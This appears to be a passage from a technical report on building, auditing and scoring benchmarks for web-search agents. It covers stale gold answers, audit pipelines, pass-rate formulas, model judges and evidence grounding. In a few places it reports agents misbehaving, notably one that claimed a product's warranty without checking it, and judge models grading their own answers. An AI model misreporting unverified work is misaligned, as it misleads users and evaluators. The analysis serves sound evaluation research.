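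Only 39 of the 71 questions have sets as answers, and the two rules are equivalent for the rest. So on more than a quarter of the set questions, Gemma gave a correct but incomplete answer. The relaxed rule is lenient, however, since an agent can pass by naming one safe member of a set of 20.

Even under the relaxed rule, an incomplete stored set penalises the most thorough agents. Before the basketball question was repaired, an agent that found Vezenkov as well as the three stored players would have failed under both rules, because the judge would have counted him as a wrong addition. An agent that found only the three stored players would have passed.

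Checking that a set is complete is harder than checking that each member belongs, because the builder has to rule out every other player in ten years of drafts. Proving that a single answer is unique also means ruling out alternatives, but the builder can keep adding conditions until λ is tiny. A question that asks for a set needs conditions broad enough for several things to meet, and broad conditions usually leave many near misses to check. The chance of missing a member also grows with the size of the set. If a builder has an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten members, the chance of finding all ten is about 60%.

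Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accept a set as complete on any of three grounds: a document gives the full list or its size, the question fixes a list of candidates and someone has checked them all, or a recorded search has left no plausible candidate unresolved. The third is the weakest because the search may have missed a candidate. A builder can often avoid it by choosing questions for which a reliable count exists. If the lighthouse authority's register records five lighthouses in the archipelago from before 1860, and the builder has confirmed five, the builder doesn't need to look for a sixth.

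## Errors and ageing in the stored answers

Even when a question has only one correct answer, the stored answer may have been wrong from the start or become wrong since. A judge that only compares an agent's answer with the stored one can't detect either problem, so someone has to check the stored answer against the evidence.

### Four faults and their repairs

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues came across four kinds of fault when they moved questions from older datasets onto the fixed corpus of CMASS:

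| Fault | Question | Stored answer | What the audit found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was never true | How many US states have their lowest point either on the Atlantic or in "Mississippi County", and a geographic centre further south than New Jersey? | 8 | Kentucky's lowest point is on the Mississippi River, but in Fulton County | Answer changed to 7 |
| It was true and has changed | How many times has the author of *Negotiating with the Dead* made the Booker Prize shortlist? | Five | Margaret Atwood made it again in 2019 | Question excluded |
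| The available sources don't support it | Which months from 2020 to 2023 meet a condition on US gasoline prices? | A list that includes August and September 2023 | The price table they retrieved ends in April 2023 | Period cut to 2020–2022 |
| Sources conflict | What are the distances of six exoplanets, in increasing order? | 520 light-years for one of them, MWC 758 c | Documents give about 460, 500 or 650 | Distances dropped, names and order kept |

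The Kentucky error probably came from confusing the river with the county. Such errors are easy to miss in a total, because a list that wrongly includes one state and wrongly omits another still gives the correct number. The audit therefore has to rebuild the list of states behind the number.

Updating the Atwood answer to six would have broken a rule that HotpotQA questions must keep their answers, and six would have become wrong the next time she was shortlisted. The same rules allow one added qualifier, and "by the end of 2018" might have kept the question usable if the corpus had evidence for it.

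The gasoline answer may well be right, but a table that ends in April can't confirm August or show whether other late months belong on the list. Shortening the period removes the months that nobody could check.

The exoplanet repair works because the six planets come in the same order whichever distance is correct. A builder has to check that two figures measure the same thing before treating them as a conflict. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark with deliberately misleading documents, requires a contradiction to concern the same entity, period and question constraints. If two betas for Nokia differ only because they cover different periods, both can be right, and the repair is to specify the period.

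It can be hard to tell an outdated answer from one that was never correct. One CMASS question counts Louisa May Alcott's siblings, and its stored answer of 2 omits a brother who lived for two days. The answer was already wrong when the builders wrote the question, because they relied on a list of sisters, while other documents mention the brother. Adding a date would fix the Atwood question but not this one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues repaired it by changing "siblings" to "sisters".

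### Why "beta below 1" goes stale

The Nokia question from Du and colleagues combines a dated condition, a net loss in the quarter ending 31 March 2025, with an undated one, a beta below 1. The loss will still be 59 million euros in ten years unless Nokia restates its accounts. The beta of 0.626 has no such protection, because of how data providers calculate it:

β = Cov(*r*ₛ, *r*ₘ) / Var(*r*ₘ)

Here *r*ₛ is the return on the share and *r*ₘ the return on the market, both measured over recent months or years. Each new calculation adds the latest returns and drops the oldest, so beta changes even if nothing happens at the company. If the condition "beta below 1" has no date, it refers to beta on the day you read it.

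The question can go wrong in two ways. Nokia's beta could rise above 1, which would make the gold answer false, or a second company could come to meet all the conditions. Suppose another technology company in Espoo also lost money in that quarter, but its beta was 1.1 when the builder checked. If its beta falls to 0.95, the question has two correct answers, although every value stored for Nokia still passes. A builder who rechecks only the sub-answers will miss this, so the exclusions that relied on an undated condition need rechecking too.

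Small risks add up across conditions. If each undated condition has a chance *s* of becoming false for the gold answer in any year, independently of the others, the probability that *n* such conditions all stay true for *T* years is (1 − *s*)ⁿᵀ. With three conditions and an assumed risk of 5% a year, that is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, after two years. Roughly a quarter of such questions would then have a false gold answer, not counting any new rival answers.

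Adding a date to a condition can make it harder to check. Many financial sites show only today's beta, so an agent asked for the figure on 19 September 2025 may have to recalculate it from old prices, which it can't do without knowing which market index and period to use. The builder should save the provider's page on the day of the check and name the provider in the question. It may be simpler to replace beta with a dated figure from the company's published accounts.

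### From 1,266 questions to 830

OpenAI released BrowseComp's questions and answers without the pages that support them. Chen and colleagues had to find those pages again for BrowseComp-Plus, and they lost questions at every step:

1. **Proposed evidence: 1,142 left.** They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find a web page for each clue. It failed on 124 questions, either because its output was in the wrong format or because it had too little confidence to reply.
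2. **Retrievable pages: 1,005 left.** A program tried to download every page that o3 had cited. Some addresses were invented, and other pages resisted downloading. A single missing page could leave a clue without support, so they dropped all 137 questions that had one.
3. **Human checking: 830 left.** Fourteen university students checked the support for each clue and for the whole question. When the evidence fell short, they had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

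The students spent over 400 hours labelling, or about 24 minutes on each question that reached them. When they checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

A dropped question wasn't necessarily wrong. Of the 436 dropped questions, 261 were dropped before anyone looked at them, because a model or a download had failed. Among those that people did examine, the most common problem was a lack of evidence. Chen and colleagues also removed 42 questions that depend on distances in Google Maps. An agent with a map service could answer them, but a collection of documents can't hold the distance between every pair of places.

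Only some of the dropped questions had real faults, so these figures don't show that a third of BrowseComp is faulty. Thirteen of the dropped questions were ambiguous, including one that asks for the forum username of a story's author. The stored username is correct, but the story credits three authors.

Passing didn't prove that a question was sound either, since Zhao and colleagues later confirmed errors in ten of the 200 passing questions they examined. Both o3 and the students started from the gold answer and looked for support, which works well for finding unsupported clues but poorly for finding a second answer.

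### An audit that can change the question

The CMASS audit can repair a question as well as reject it. It has six stages:

1. **Constraint audit.** An agent lists the question's conditions and marks the evidence for each as complete, partial or missing.
2. **Answer reconstruction.** The agent works out the answer again from that evidence, recalculates any total and compares the result with the stored answer.
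3. **Limited revision.** If the question fails, another agent first searches again for the missing evidence. Only if that doesn't help may it edit the question or answer, and then it must make the smallest edit that the rules allow.
4. **Adversarial check.** Other agents look for rival answers and missing members, and verify what they find.
5. **Human review.** One of the researchers accepts the question, asks for fixes or rejects it.
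6. **Final check.** A fresh agent rereads the documents and looks for omissions. HotpotQA questions skip this stage because their revisions can't remove conditions or change answers. A script then confirms that every quotation appears in the document it came from.

A revised question goes back to the beginning, and the reviewer has to approve it again, because a repair can introduce an error. Cutting a period from four years to three, for instance, changes which months belong in the answer.

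The limits on revision matter just as much, because an agent that could edit freely could make almost any question pass by deleting whatever it couldn't support. The rules for DeepSearchQA allow changes to years and thresholds, with a full recheck of the answer. The rules for BrowseComp-Plus allow changes to the answer only to correct typing errors.

The result was 423 questions:

| Most significant change | Questions |
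|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| Question narrowed | 92 |
| Question reworded | 42 |
| Condition removed | 23 |
| Answer changed | 23 |

The 23 changed answers, 5% of the originals, don't measure how many of the original answers were wrong. Sixteen come from Total Recall QA, a dataset with many questions about totals, whose rules let an agent change what a question asks for when its wording reveals the answer. One such question asked for the earliest release year in a list of "1958 comedy films", so the original answer was correct but already in the question. The revised version asks when the films' cartoon series released their first shorts, and its answer is 1930. The 23 also don't include wrong answers that led to a question's exclusion, as Atwood's did.

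The audit also rejected most questions, keeping 80 of BrowseComp-Plus's 830 and 71 of DeepSearchQA's 900. This is probably due more to the corpus and the search tool than to the questions themselves, because a question fails if the agents can't find evidence for every condition, even when that evidence is in the corpus.

### When the expert is wrong

Both audits rely on human judgment, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such judgment is in *DeepFact*. They argue that a benchmark built from one-time expert labels treats those labels as the truth, so a model loses points for correct answers wherever the expert was wrong. As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

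In their experiment, PhD students judged whether claims in AI-written research reports on their own specialities had support in the scientific literature. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these were real claims with a clear source, and the researchers had inserted an error into the others. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

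Huang and colleagues then had the students act as auditors, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent, the challenger, checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence. The auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger. The agent is scored only after this, against the updated labels. With a stronger agent in each round, the students' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9%.

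The starting figure looks worse than it would for ordinary claims because 120 of the 143 test claims contained an inserted error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students were evidently too trusting, but only 27% of claims without inserted errors lacked support, so a trusting reader would make fewer mistakes on those.

The improvement might also have come from reading the claims a second time, since no group of students repeated the work without an agent. The first audit round provides some evidence against that. The students corrected 22.4% of the test claims after seeing an agent that was right. On the 11.2% of claims where both the student and the agent had been wrong, no student found the mistake. An agent that was wrong misled them on another 2.8%.

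Those shared mistakes are the method's main weakness. An audit that starts from disagreement will never examine a wrong label that the agent agrees with, so the next agent has to be better or at least different. Huang and colleagues also warn that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the habits of the agents that proposed them. They plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

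The first labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audit rounds that followed took 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7%. Skipping disputes to save more time can lower accuracy. In a simulation, auditing only a quarter of the disputes gave 76.2% accuracy after three rounds, while auditing three quarters gave 89.5%, nearly as good as auditing all of them.

Most conditions in a web benchmark are easier to judge than a claim about a whole scientific literature. A student can look up Nokia's loss in a few minutes, for example, and will rarely get it wrong. The result applies more to checking whether there are rival answers or whether a set is complete, because a reviewer then has to go through a lot of evidence and nothing shows when they have missed something.

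### Freezing, dating and re-verifying

A builder can protect stored answers from change in three ways, and each gives up something different:

| Method | What it keeps stable | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | The evidence and the means of searching it | Recent facts, and questions the corpus can't support |
| Dated conditions on the live web | Whether the answer is true | Control over the pages, and protection against leaked answers |
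| Regular re-verification | The match between the answer and the present | Simple comparison with earlier scores, and the builder's time |

Freezing the documents doesn't correct an answer that was already out of date. The Atwood question predates the 2019 shortlist, but the CMASS corpus includes that shortlist, so an agent that read the documents carefully would have been marked wrong. The corpus also ages as models are trained on newer data. Unless the question specifies a date, an agent whose training data includes a later shortlist may give a currently correct answer that disagrees with the corpus.

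Conditions tied to a specific date stay true on the live web, but their evidence may not stay online. Websites close, and a redesign can remove old figures. The answers also remain valid after they leak, so an agent that has memorised them can keep using them.

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and bans absolute dates. Its questions ask for financial figures such as a share's closing price on "the most recent trading day". Each question has a small program that fetches the figure from a professional data service every day. Over three days in September 2026, the answers to 76 of 109 questions (70%) changed at least once. A leaked answer key is therefore of little use after a day, since someone who submitted the previous day's answers would have failed 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third.

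This works only where a program can fetch the answer. All the questions in that test needed a single call to the data service, and outsiders can't freely use the service to rerun the programs. Automatic updating also doesn't remove ambiguity. For a share that hardly trades, Wang and colleagues define the latest session as the last one with a trade, but agents often reported a later day with no trades. To keep scores comparable, they record the date with each day's saved answers instead of in the question, and anyone reporting a score has to cite the set of answers used.

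Without such records, a changing benchmark soon becomes several different ones. WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites, has not been actively maintained by its creators, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how others updated it in their own ways. One group excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. *Back to Basics* (2026) kept 536 tasks, moved the dates in many travel bookings forward by three years, and warned that its scores aren't comparable with those on the full set. *RMSWeb* (2026) ran all its models in the same period, so that changes to the websites affected them more equally.

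How much upkeep stored answers need depends on the tasks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reviewed older web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reduces the work by replaying recorded visits to the websites, which needs no language model. A task stays if at least three replays reach their recorded final pages. Otherwise, a model that knows the target checks whether the task is still possible. Replaying visits would be too weak a check for factual questions, because a page can keep its address while the figure on it changes. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) has people check the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose stored data came from websites. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans to replace questions only once a year because generating new ones is expensive. It will remove those that most leading models can answer without searching.

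Whichever method a builder chooses, a corrected answer changes what earlier scores mean. Huang and colleagues recommend publishing numbered versions with a list of changes, and comparing agents either on one frozen version or by regrading their saved answers. These answers are worth saving because regrading them takes far fewer resources than running the agents again.

Builders can also limit the work by recording how often each condition needs checking, as Wang and colleagues do for whole questions. For the Nokia item, the loss in early 2025 would need no routine check, while the headquarters would need perhaps one check a year and beta one a month. If the builder specified a date for beta and saved the provider's page, only the headquarters would still need routine checks.

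## Turning test results into a score

Once the stored answers are sound, a judge can check an agent's runs against them. A benchmark with several hundred items produces a few thousand verdicts, which the builder has to reduce to one or two numbers so that people can compare agents.

### Accuracy and pass rate

Accuracy depends only on the final answers. For a benchmark with *n* items, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the judge accepts the agent's final answer to item *i*, and 0 if not. Then

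accuracy = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ*) / *n*

Pass rate depends on the tests of individual conditions. Suppose item *i* has *mᵢ* tests and the agent passes *pᵢ* of them. The builder can average over tests or over items:

- over tests: (*p*₁ + … + *pₙ*) / (*m*₁ + … + *mₙ*)
- over items: (*p*₁/*m*₁ + … + *pₙ*/*mₙ*) / *n*

Averaging over tests and averaging over items give the same pass rate if every item has the same number of tests, but otherwise the results can differ widely. Suppose an agent passes both tests on one item and two of the eight tests on another. Its pass rate is 40% over tests (4 of 10) and 62.5% over items (the average of 100% and 25%). Averaging over tests gives the second item four times the weight of the first, so splitting a condition into more tests makes its item count for more. Averaging over items avoids this, so it is the better default.

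Du and colleagues report both accuracy and pass rate but give no formula for the pass rate. Their published examples have three or four tests each, so the choice of formula probably makes little difference to their figures.

### When the two measures disagree

In 2025 they tested 14 models on InfoMosaic-Bench with only a web search tool. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the results are still a good illustration of how the two measures can come apart:

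| Model | Right answers (of 621) | Accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 237 | 38.2% | 67.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48 | 7.7% | 33.8% |

GLM-4.5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Qwen3-32B, yet Qwen3-32B passed more of the tests. A little algebra narrows down the possible reasons. If *A* is accuracy, *R* the share of tests passed on items the model got right, and *W* the share passed on items it got wrong, then, averaging over items,

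pass rate = *A* × *R* + (1 − *A*) × *W*

Suppose each model passed every test on the items it got right, so *R* is 100%. Then *W* is about 47% for GPT-5, 28% for Qwen3-32B and 8% for GLM-4.5. GLM-4.5 could match Qwen3-32B's 28% only if it passed just 22% of the tests on questions it answered correctly. So either GLM-4.5's wrong replies contained very few of the stored values, or its right replies often left them out. The published totals don't show which, but reporting *R* and *W* separately would.

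### What a pass means when the answer is wrong

The judge in InfoMosaic-Bench compares the agent's reply with stored facts about the gold answer. Suppose an agent answers the Nokia question with another company from Espoo, which lost 12 million euros in the quarter and has a beta of 1.3. It meets two of the three conditions, the headquarters and the loss, but the reply matches only one of the three stored values, the headquarters, because the stored loss is 59 million euros.

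A pass rate of this kind measures how much of the gold answer's record appears in the reply. Zhao and colleagues instead measure how many conditions the agent's own candidate meets. The two measures can give different numbers for the same reply, so a builder needs to state which one a "pass" refers to.

A test of the reply also depends on what the agent writes down. An agent that replies only "NOK" has the right answer but gives the judge no sub-answers to compare. An agent with the wrong company can pass a test by copying "headquarters: Espoo, Finland" from the question. An agent can also write down things it never checked. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find a product with a two-year warranty and put it in a shopping cart. The agent added a dress without scrolling down to the warranty details, then claimed that the dress had a two-year warranty.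 A judge that read only the agent's words would have marked the warranty test as passed.

One remedy is to require every agent to return a table with a value and a source for each condition. Terse and talkative agents are then scored on the same basis, although the table also reminds the agent what to check, which a real user's request might not do. Another remedy is to score the search record instead of the reply. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) includes a judge prompt that compares the facts the agent retrieved with the facts in the gold answer. This method gives credit to an agent that found everything but wrote little, but it also gives credit for values in documents that the agent opened and ignored.

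### The case for and against partial credit

Partial credit is most useful when accuracy is low. Seven of the 14 models that Du and colleagues tested answered between 4.8% and 9.0% of the questions correctly, a range too narrow to tell them apart with confidence. Their pass rates, which give partial credit, ranged more widely, from 15.7% to 33.8%.

Partial credit also makes sense when each part of an answer is useful by itself. In *DeepWeb-Bench*, every task is a table covering eight questions about each of eight companies or similar entities, and the grader gives each of the 64 cells a score of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. An answer might get 0.5 if it has the right direction of change but a figure outside the permitted tolerance. A table with 40 good cells provides 40 usable figures, so the average cell score is a fair summary.

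Most of the questions in this report need an answer that meets every condition. Someone who asks for the one company that meets four conditions has no use for a company that meets three, and may be worse off than with no answer, since the evidence for the three makes the company look right. This mistake is common. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, examined 63 BrowseComp-Plus questions that an agent running GPT-5-mini got wrong. In 30 of them, the agent settled on an answer that met only some of the clues, and each time it supplied a citation.

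*K-BrowseComp* describes a failure called candidate capture, in which an agent settles on a plausible candidate before checking the earlier conditions and then searches only for facts about that candidate. One question required the agent to go from a company to a brand, then to a chain of shops and an award-winning product. The agent looked up award-winning products first, settled on a plausible group of brands, and collected products from those. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which often kept searching within a weak hypothesis. If the tests measure how many conditions the agent's candidate meets, this searching can raise the score without bringing the agent closer to the answer.

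A plain average also gives every condition the same weight. Under the rates assumed earlier for the Austin question, 1% of companies have their headquarters in Austin and 10% had a share price in the required range, so the headquarters condition leaves a tenth as many candidates. Because such shares multiply, their logarithms add, so a builder could weight each test by log₁₀(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of candidates that meet the condition. The headquarters test would then count 2 and the share-price test 1. Zhao and colleagues weight all their checks equally but suggest weighting them by importance in future work. However, the builder has to estimate the shares, and conditions that the same candidates tend to meet would each add weight for much the same information.

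### Three rules applied to one item

The lighthouse question has four conditions (age, height, fire and keeper), and its gold answer is Varnholm. The test for a condition passes if the reply states a correct fact about the lighthouse it names and that fact meets the condition.

The builder could combine the four results in at least three ways. *Averaging* gives the share of tests passed, *p*/*m*. *All-or-nothing scoring* gives 100 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Gating* requires one condition, here the keeper, to pass before the others count, and then averages. The gated score is *g* × *p*/*m*, where *g* is 1 if the gate passes and 0 if it fails.

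| Reply | Accuracy | Average | All or nothing | Gated on the keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholm, with all four facts right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Varnholm, with the wrong height | 100 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Skarholm, which is old, tall and once burned, but had no such keeper | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Varnholm, with no supporting facts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives 75 both to a reply that describes the right lighthouse but gets its height wrong and to a reply about the wrong lighthouse. All-or-nothing scoring gives both replies 0. Of the three rules, only gating gives them different scores. Agents do make slips like the wrong height. *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping plans, describes an agent that retrieves a price of ¥100 and writes ¥150 in the itinerary.

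Gating also has weaknesses. The builder has to choose the gate, and if another lighthouse also had a keeper who entered parliament, a reply that named it could still earn partial credit. If the judge wrongly marks the gate as failed, the agent loses all credit for the item. Choosing the gate is easier for a chain, because the structure of the question determines it. In the Korean poetry question, the poet is the natural gate for everything that follows.

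The bare answer "Varnholm" gets full marks for accuracy but no credit under any of the three rules. No combination of condition tests can replace accuracy, so the builder should publish both. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports both a success rate and a partial completion score.

### What to do with "not found"

A judge that looks for evidence often finds none for or against. Zhao and colleagues let the judge mark each check as supported, contradicted or not found. They give each verdict a number and average the numbers across checks. They use the result to choose among an agent's candidate answers, not to grade a benchmark, but their comparison of scoring rules is also relevant to grading.

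For each question, the agent made four attempts, and the program picked the candidate with the highest score. The table gives the share of questions for which that candidate was right, on 200 questions from each benchmark:

| Points for contradicted / not found / supported | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini, DeepSearchQA | Gemini 3 Flash, BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
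| 0 / 0 / 1 | 60.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.0% |
| 0 / 1 / 1 | 50.5% | 73.5% | 64.5% | 85.5% |
| The model chooses a score after reading all the verdicts | 60.5% | 75.0% | 66.5% | 89.5% |

Half credit for "not found" made almost no difference, but full credit lowered GPT-5-mini's result on BrowseComp-Plus by ten points. A single attempt without any checking gets 49.5% on that benchmark, so full credit removed nearly all the benefit of checking.

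The hand-reviewed verdicts suggest why. Of the 60 checks on GPT-5-mini's wrong candidates, 26 came back supported, 31 not found and 3 contradicted. Under the strict rule, right candidates average about 95% and wrong ones 43%. If "not found" counts as support, right candidates get 100% and wrong ones 95%, so the score barely separates them. Contradictions are rare because few pages state what someone did not do, for example that a lighthouse keeper did not enter parliament.

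The strict rule makes sense for grading, since an agent shouldn't earn credit for a condition that nobody has shown to be true. The builder should still store "not found" and "contradicted" as separate verdicts, because a high rate of "not found" on correct answers points to a problem with the judge or the documents, neither of which the agent controls.

### Four tests are not four samples

Whatever the rule, a score needs an error bar, and the error bar has to allow for the dependence between tests of the same item. Suppose each item has *m* tests whose results have the same variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two. The sum of the *m* results has a variance of *m*σ² from the tests themselves and *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

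(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Correlation inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets. Dividing the number of tests by this factor gives the number of independent tests that would produce the same variance.

If each of InfoMosaic-Bench's 621 items had four tests, there would be 2,484 tests. If results within an item had a correlation of 0.5, we would divide that total by 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, making the tests equivalent to about 994 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for GPT-5's pass rate of 67.5% would then grow from 1.8 percentage points to 2.9.

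The assumed correlation of 0.5 may be too low. In the earlier example of an agent that finds the right company in 40% of its runs, the correlation between two tests is 0.78. At that level, 2,484 tests give about as much information as 742 independent tests, which is not many more than the 621 items. Tests along a chain may have a correlation even closer to 1.

A builder can get the error bar right without knowing ρ, usually by bootstrapping. This means drawing 621 items at random, allowing repeats and keeping each item's tests together, and calculating the pass rate of the draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the pass rates form the interval.

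Repeated runs raise the same problem, and *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to handle it. The paper reports 82.6% accuracy over three runs on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, using a system in which up to 16 agents work on one question. Resampling whole questions gave an interval from 80.3% to 84.8%. Treating the 2,490 runs as independent would have given roughly 81.1% to 84.1%, which is too narrow by a third, because a question that is hard on one run is usually hard on the others.

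When two agents take the same benchmark, it is worth comparing them question by question, because some questions are hard for both and don't show which agent is better. On InfoMosaic-Bench, GPT-5 scored 38.2% and o3 scored 36.4%, but the margin of error on GPT-5's accuracy alone is about 3.8 points. Only the question-by-question results could show whether GPT-5's 1.8-point lead reflects a real difference.

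### Who judges, and how often they are wrong

Error bars of this kind assume that every verdict is right. How safe that is depends on the judge and on the test.

String comparison would reject a beta of 0.63 when the stored value is 0.626, so InfoMosaic-Bench uses a language model to judge answers. The model's prompt allows "a small margin of error" for numbers but doesn't define it, so one judge could accept a beta of 0.65 and another reject it. A builder can prevent this by storing a tolerance with each value, such as 5%, and having a program check whether the answer falls within it.

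Model judges do well on short final answers. Zhao and colleagues found one mistake in 200. However, about 9% of the BrowseComp questions that Yoon and colleagues' system got wrong were near-misses, mostly because the judge was strict.

Tests of conditions are harder, since the judge has to read evidence instead of comparing two names. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of GPT-5-mini's 118 verdicts (96.6%) and 142 of Gemini 3 Flash's 148 (95.9%). The two judges differed more on checks that reviewers thought lacked support. Gemini passed four of its 20 such checks (20%), while GPT-5-mini passed one of its 35 (3%). Overall agreement hides this difference because most checks in the sample deserve to pass, so a judge that passes nearly everything will agree with people most of the time. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for builders to report a judge's false passes and false failures separately.

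GPT-5-mini made the opposite mistake more often. It returned "not found" for 3 of the 58 checks on correct answers, about 5%, even though the evidence supported them. Such mistakes barely affect an averaged score, but they matter a lot under all-or-nothing scoring, because a correct answer has to pass every check. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will fail about 19% of correct answers to questions with four checks, and about 47% with twelve, roughly the number those questions had.

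Model judges also disagree with each other. To decide which documents support which steps of a question, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had a second model re-judge 23,096 documents without seeing the first verdict. The two judges disagreed on 2,043 documents (8.8%), and a third call to a model settled those. The graders of *DeepWeb-Bench*, which choose between full, half and quarter marks, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.82 on 200 cells.

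In both projects, the judge was also one of the models under test. GPT-6.1 Sol marked its own answers in CMASS, and GPT-5.5 marked its own tables in *DeepWeb-Bench*, where it came first. A judge has little room for favouritism when it only has to match a name against a gold answer, but it has more when it can give a quarter mark for a "marginally relevant attempt". Adding a second judge from another company would be an easy precaution.

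A judge can also have tools of its own, so that it can open the page an agent cites. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested how much this helps. They collected 516 agent runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software, and labelled the results as successes or failures. Models then had to reproduce the labels:

| Judge | Overall F1 | Deep search tasks | Presentation tasks |
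|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini without tools | 59.0 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5-mini with tools | 72.4 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without tools | 64.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | 77.3 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro without tools | 75.1 | 81.3 | 76.1 |

Tools raised both models' scores by about 13 points. But on search tasks, a strong model without tools did nearly as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 with them. The largest gain was on presentations, where the judge can open the file and check whether the agent changed the slide.

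The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a judge that passes every run without reading it gets an F1 of 66.7 if half of the runs are successes. GPT-5-mini scored lower than that without tools. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. With tools, GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

Shi and colleagues used the majority vote of six language models as the correct label for the tasks that ask for wide tables of facts. A high score on those tasks therefore means agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes as the model being tested.

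### Right answers without evidence

Even a perfect judge of answers would give full marks to an agent that guessed. To measure how much of the supporting evidence an agent finds, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues use *hop groundedness*. For each question, it is the share of the hops that at least one retrieved document supports. They also ran every model with its tools switched off, which is known as a closed-book test. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol:

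| Source of the questions | Hop groundedness | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 75.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% |
| Total Recall QA | 79.7% | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| DeepSearchQA | 75.7% | 90.1% | 70.4% |
| HotpotQA | 90.2% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

The groundedness figures are averages over all questions, including those the model got wrong, so they give only an upper limit on how well supported its right answers were. Even if the wrong answers on DeepSearchQA had no support, the right ones could average at most 84% (75.7 divided by 90.1). On average, then, at least 16% of the steps behind a right answer had no supporting document among those the agent retrieved, unless the judges missed some valid documents.

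This is an old problem. The HotpotQA systems that failed sub-questions in 2020 were at least given the relevant paragraphs. Today's models can answer without reading the text, as the 89.7% result without tools shows.

Hop groundedness is generous in that it counts every document a search returns, even if the agent saw only a preview of up to 500 characters and never opened it. On Total Recall QA, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B covered 85.8% of the hops, more than GPT-6.1 Sol, but answered only 57.4% of the questions correctly. It apparently retrieved the evidence but couldn't put it together. Groundedness measures searching, so a builder shouldn't add it to accuracy as though the two were parts of one ability.

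The number of steps in a run is a worse substitute. In an email task from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, two agents had to find and star a message that mentioned a certain project. Both succeeded, but one opened messages one by one and took 14 actions, while the other did better by searching for the project's name and took three.

The difference between accuracy with search and closed-book accuracy, 32.5 points for BrowseComp-Plus, may not equal the contribution of search, because an agent with search doesn't necessarily keep the answers it knew without it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this by removing every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Fruitless searching led the models to abandon answers they could give without tools. With four tries and no tools, six models had averaged 26.1%. When they searched the altered collection, they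 averaged 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The search records in the same experiments suggest that agents use search mostly to confirm their own guesses. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

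The most direct fix is to ask about things the models can't know without searching. On *LiveBrowseComp*'s 335 questions about recent, little-known facts, every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets, so much of the drop probably comes from models no longer being able to rely on memory, rather than from harder questions.

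### Wrong answers with the evidence in hand

The opposite failure, in which the agent finds the information it needs but still answers wrongly, is at least as common. Yoon and colleagues found that the gold answer appeared somewhere in the search record for 195 of the 335 BrowseComp questions (58%) that their system got wrong when running on GPT-5. Du and colleagues found that the largest group of GPT-5's failures on InfoMosaic-Bench (39.6%) were cases in which the agent failed to extract key information that was already in its sources.

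*Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to exploration, meaning that the agent never established a reliable direction for its search. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true. A system with up to 16 agents reads many pages, and the right name may appear in a list that no agent had reason to examine closely. The gold answer's presence in the record shows that the agent *could* have noticed it, but not that it nearly did.

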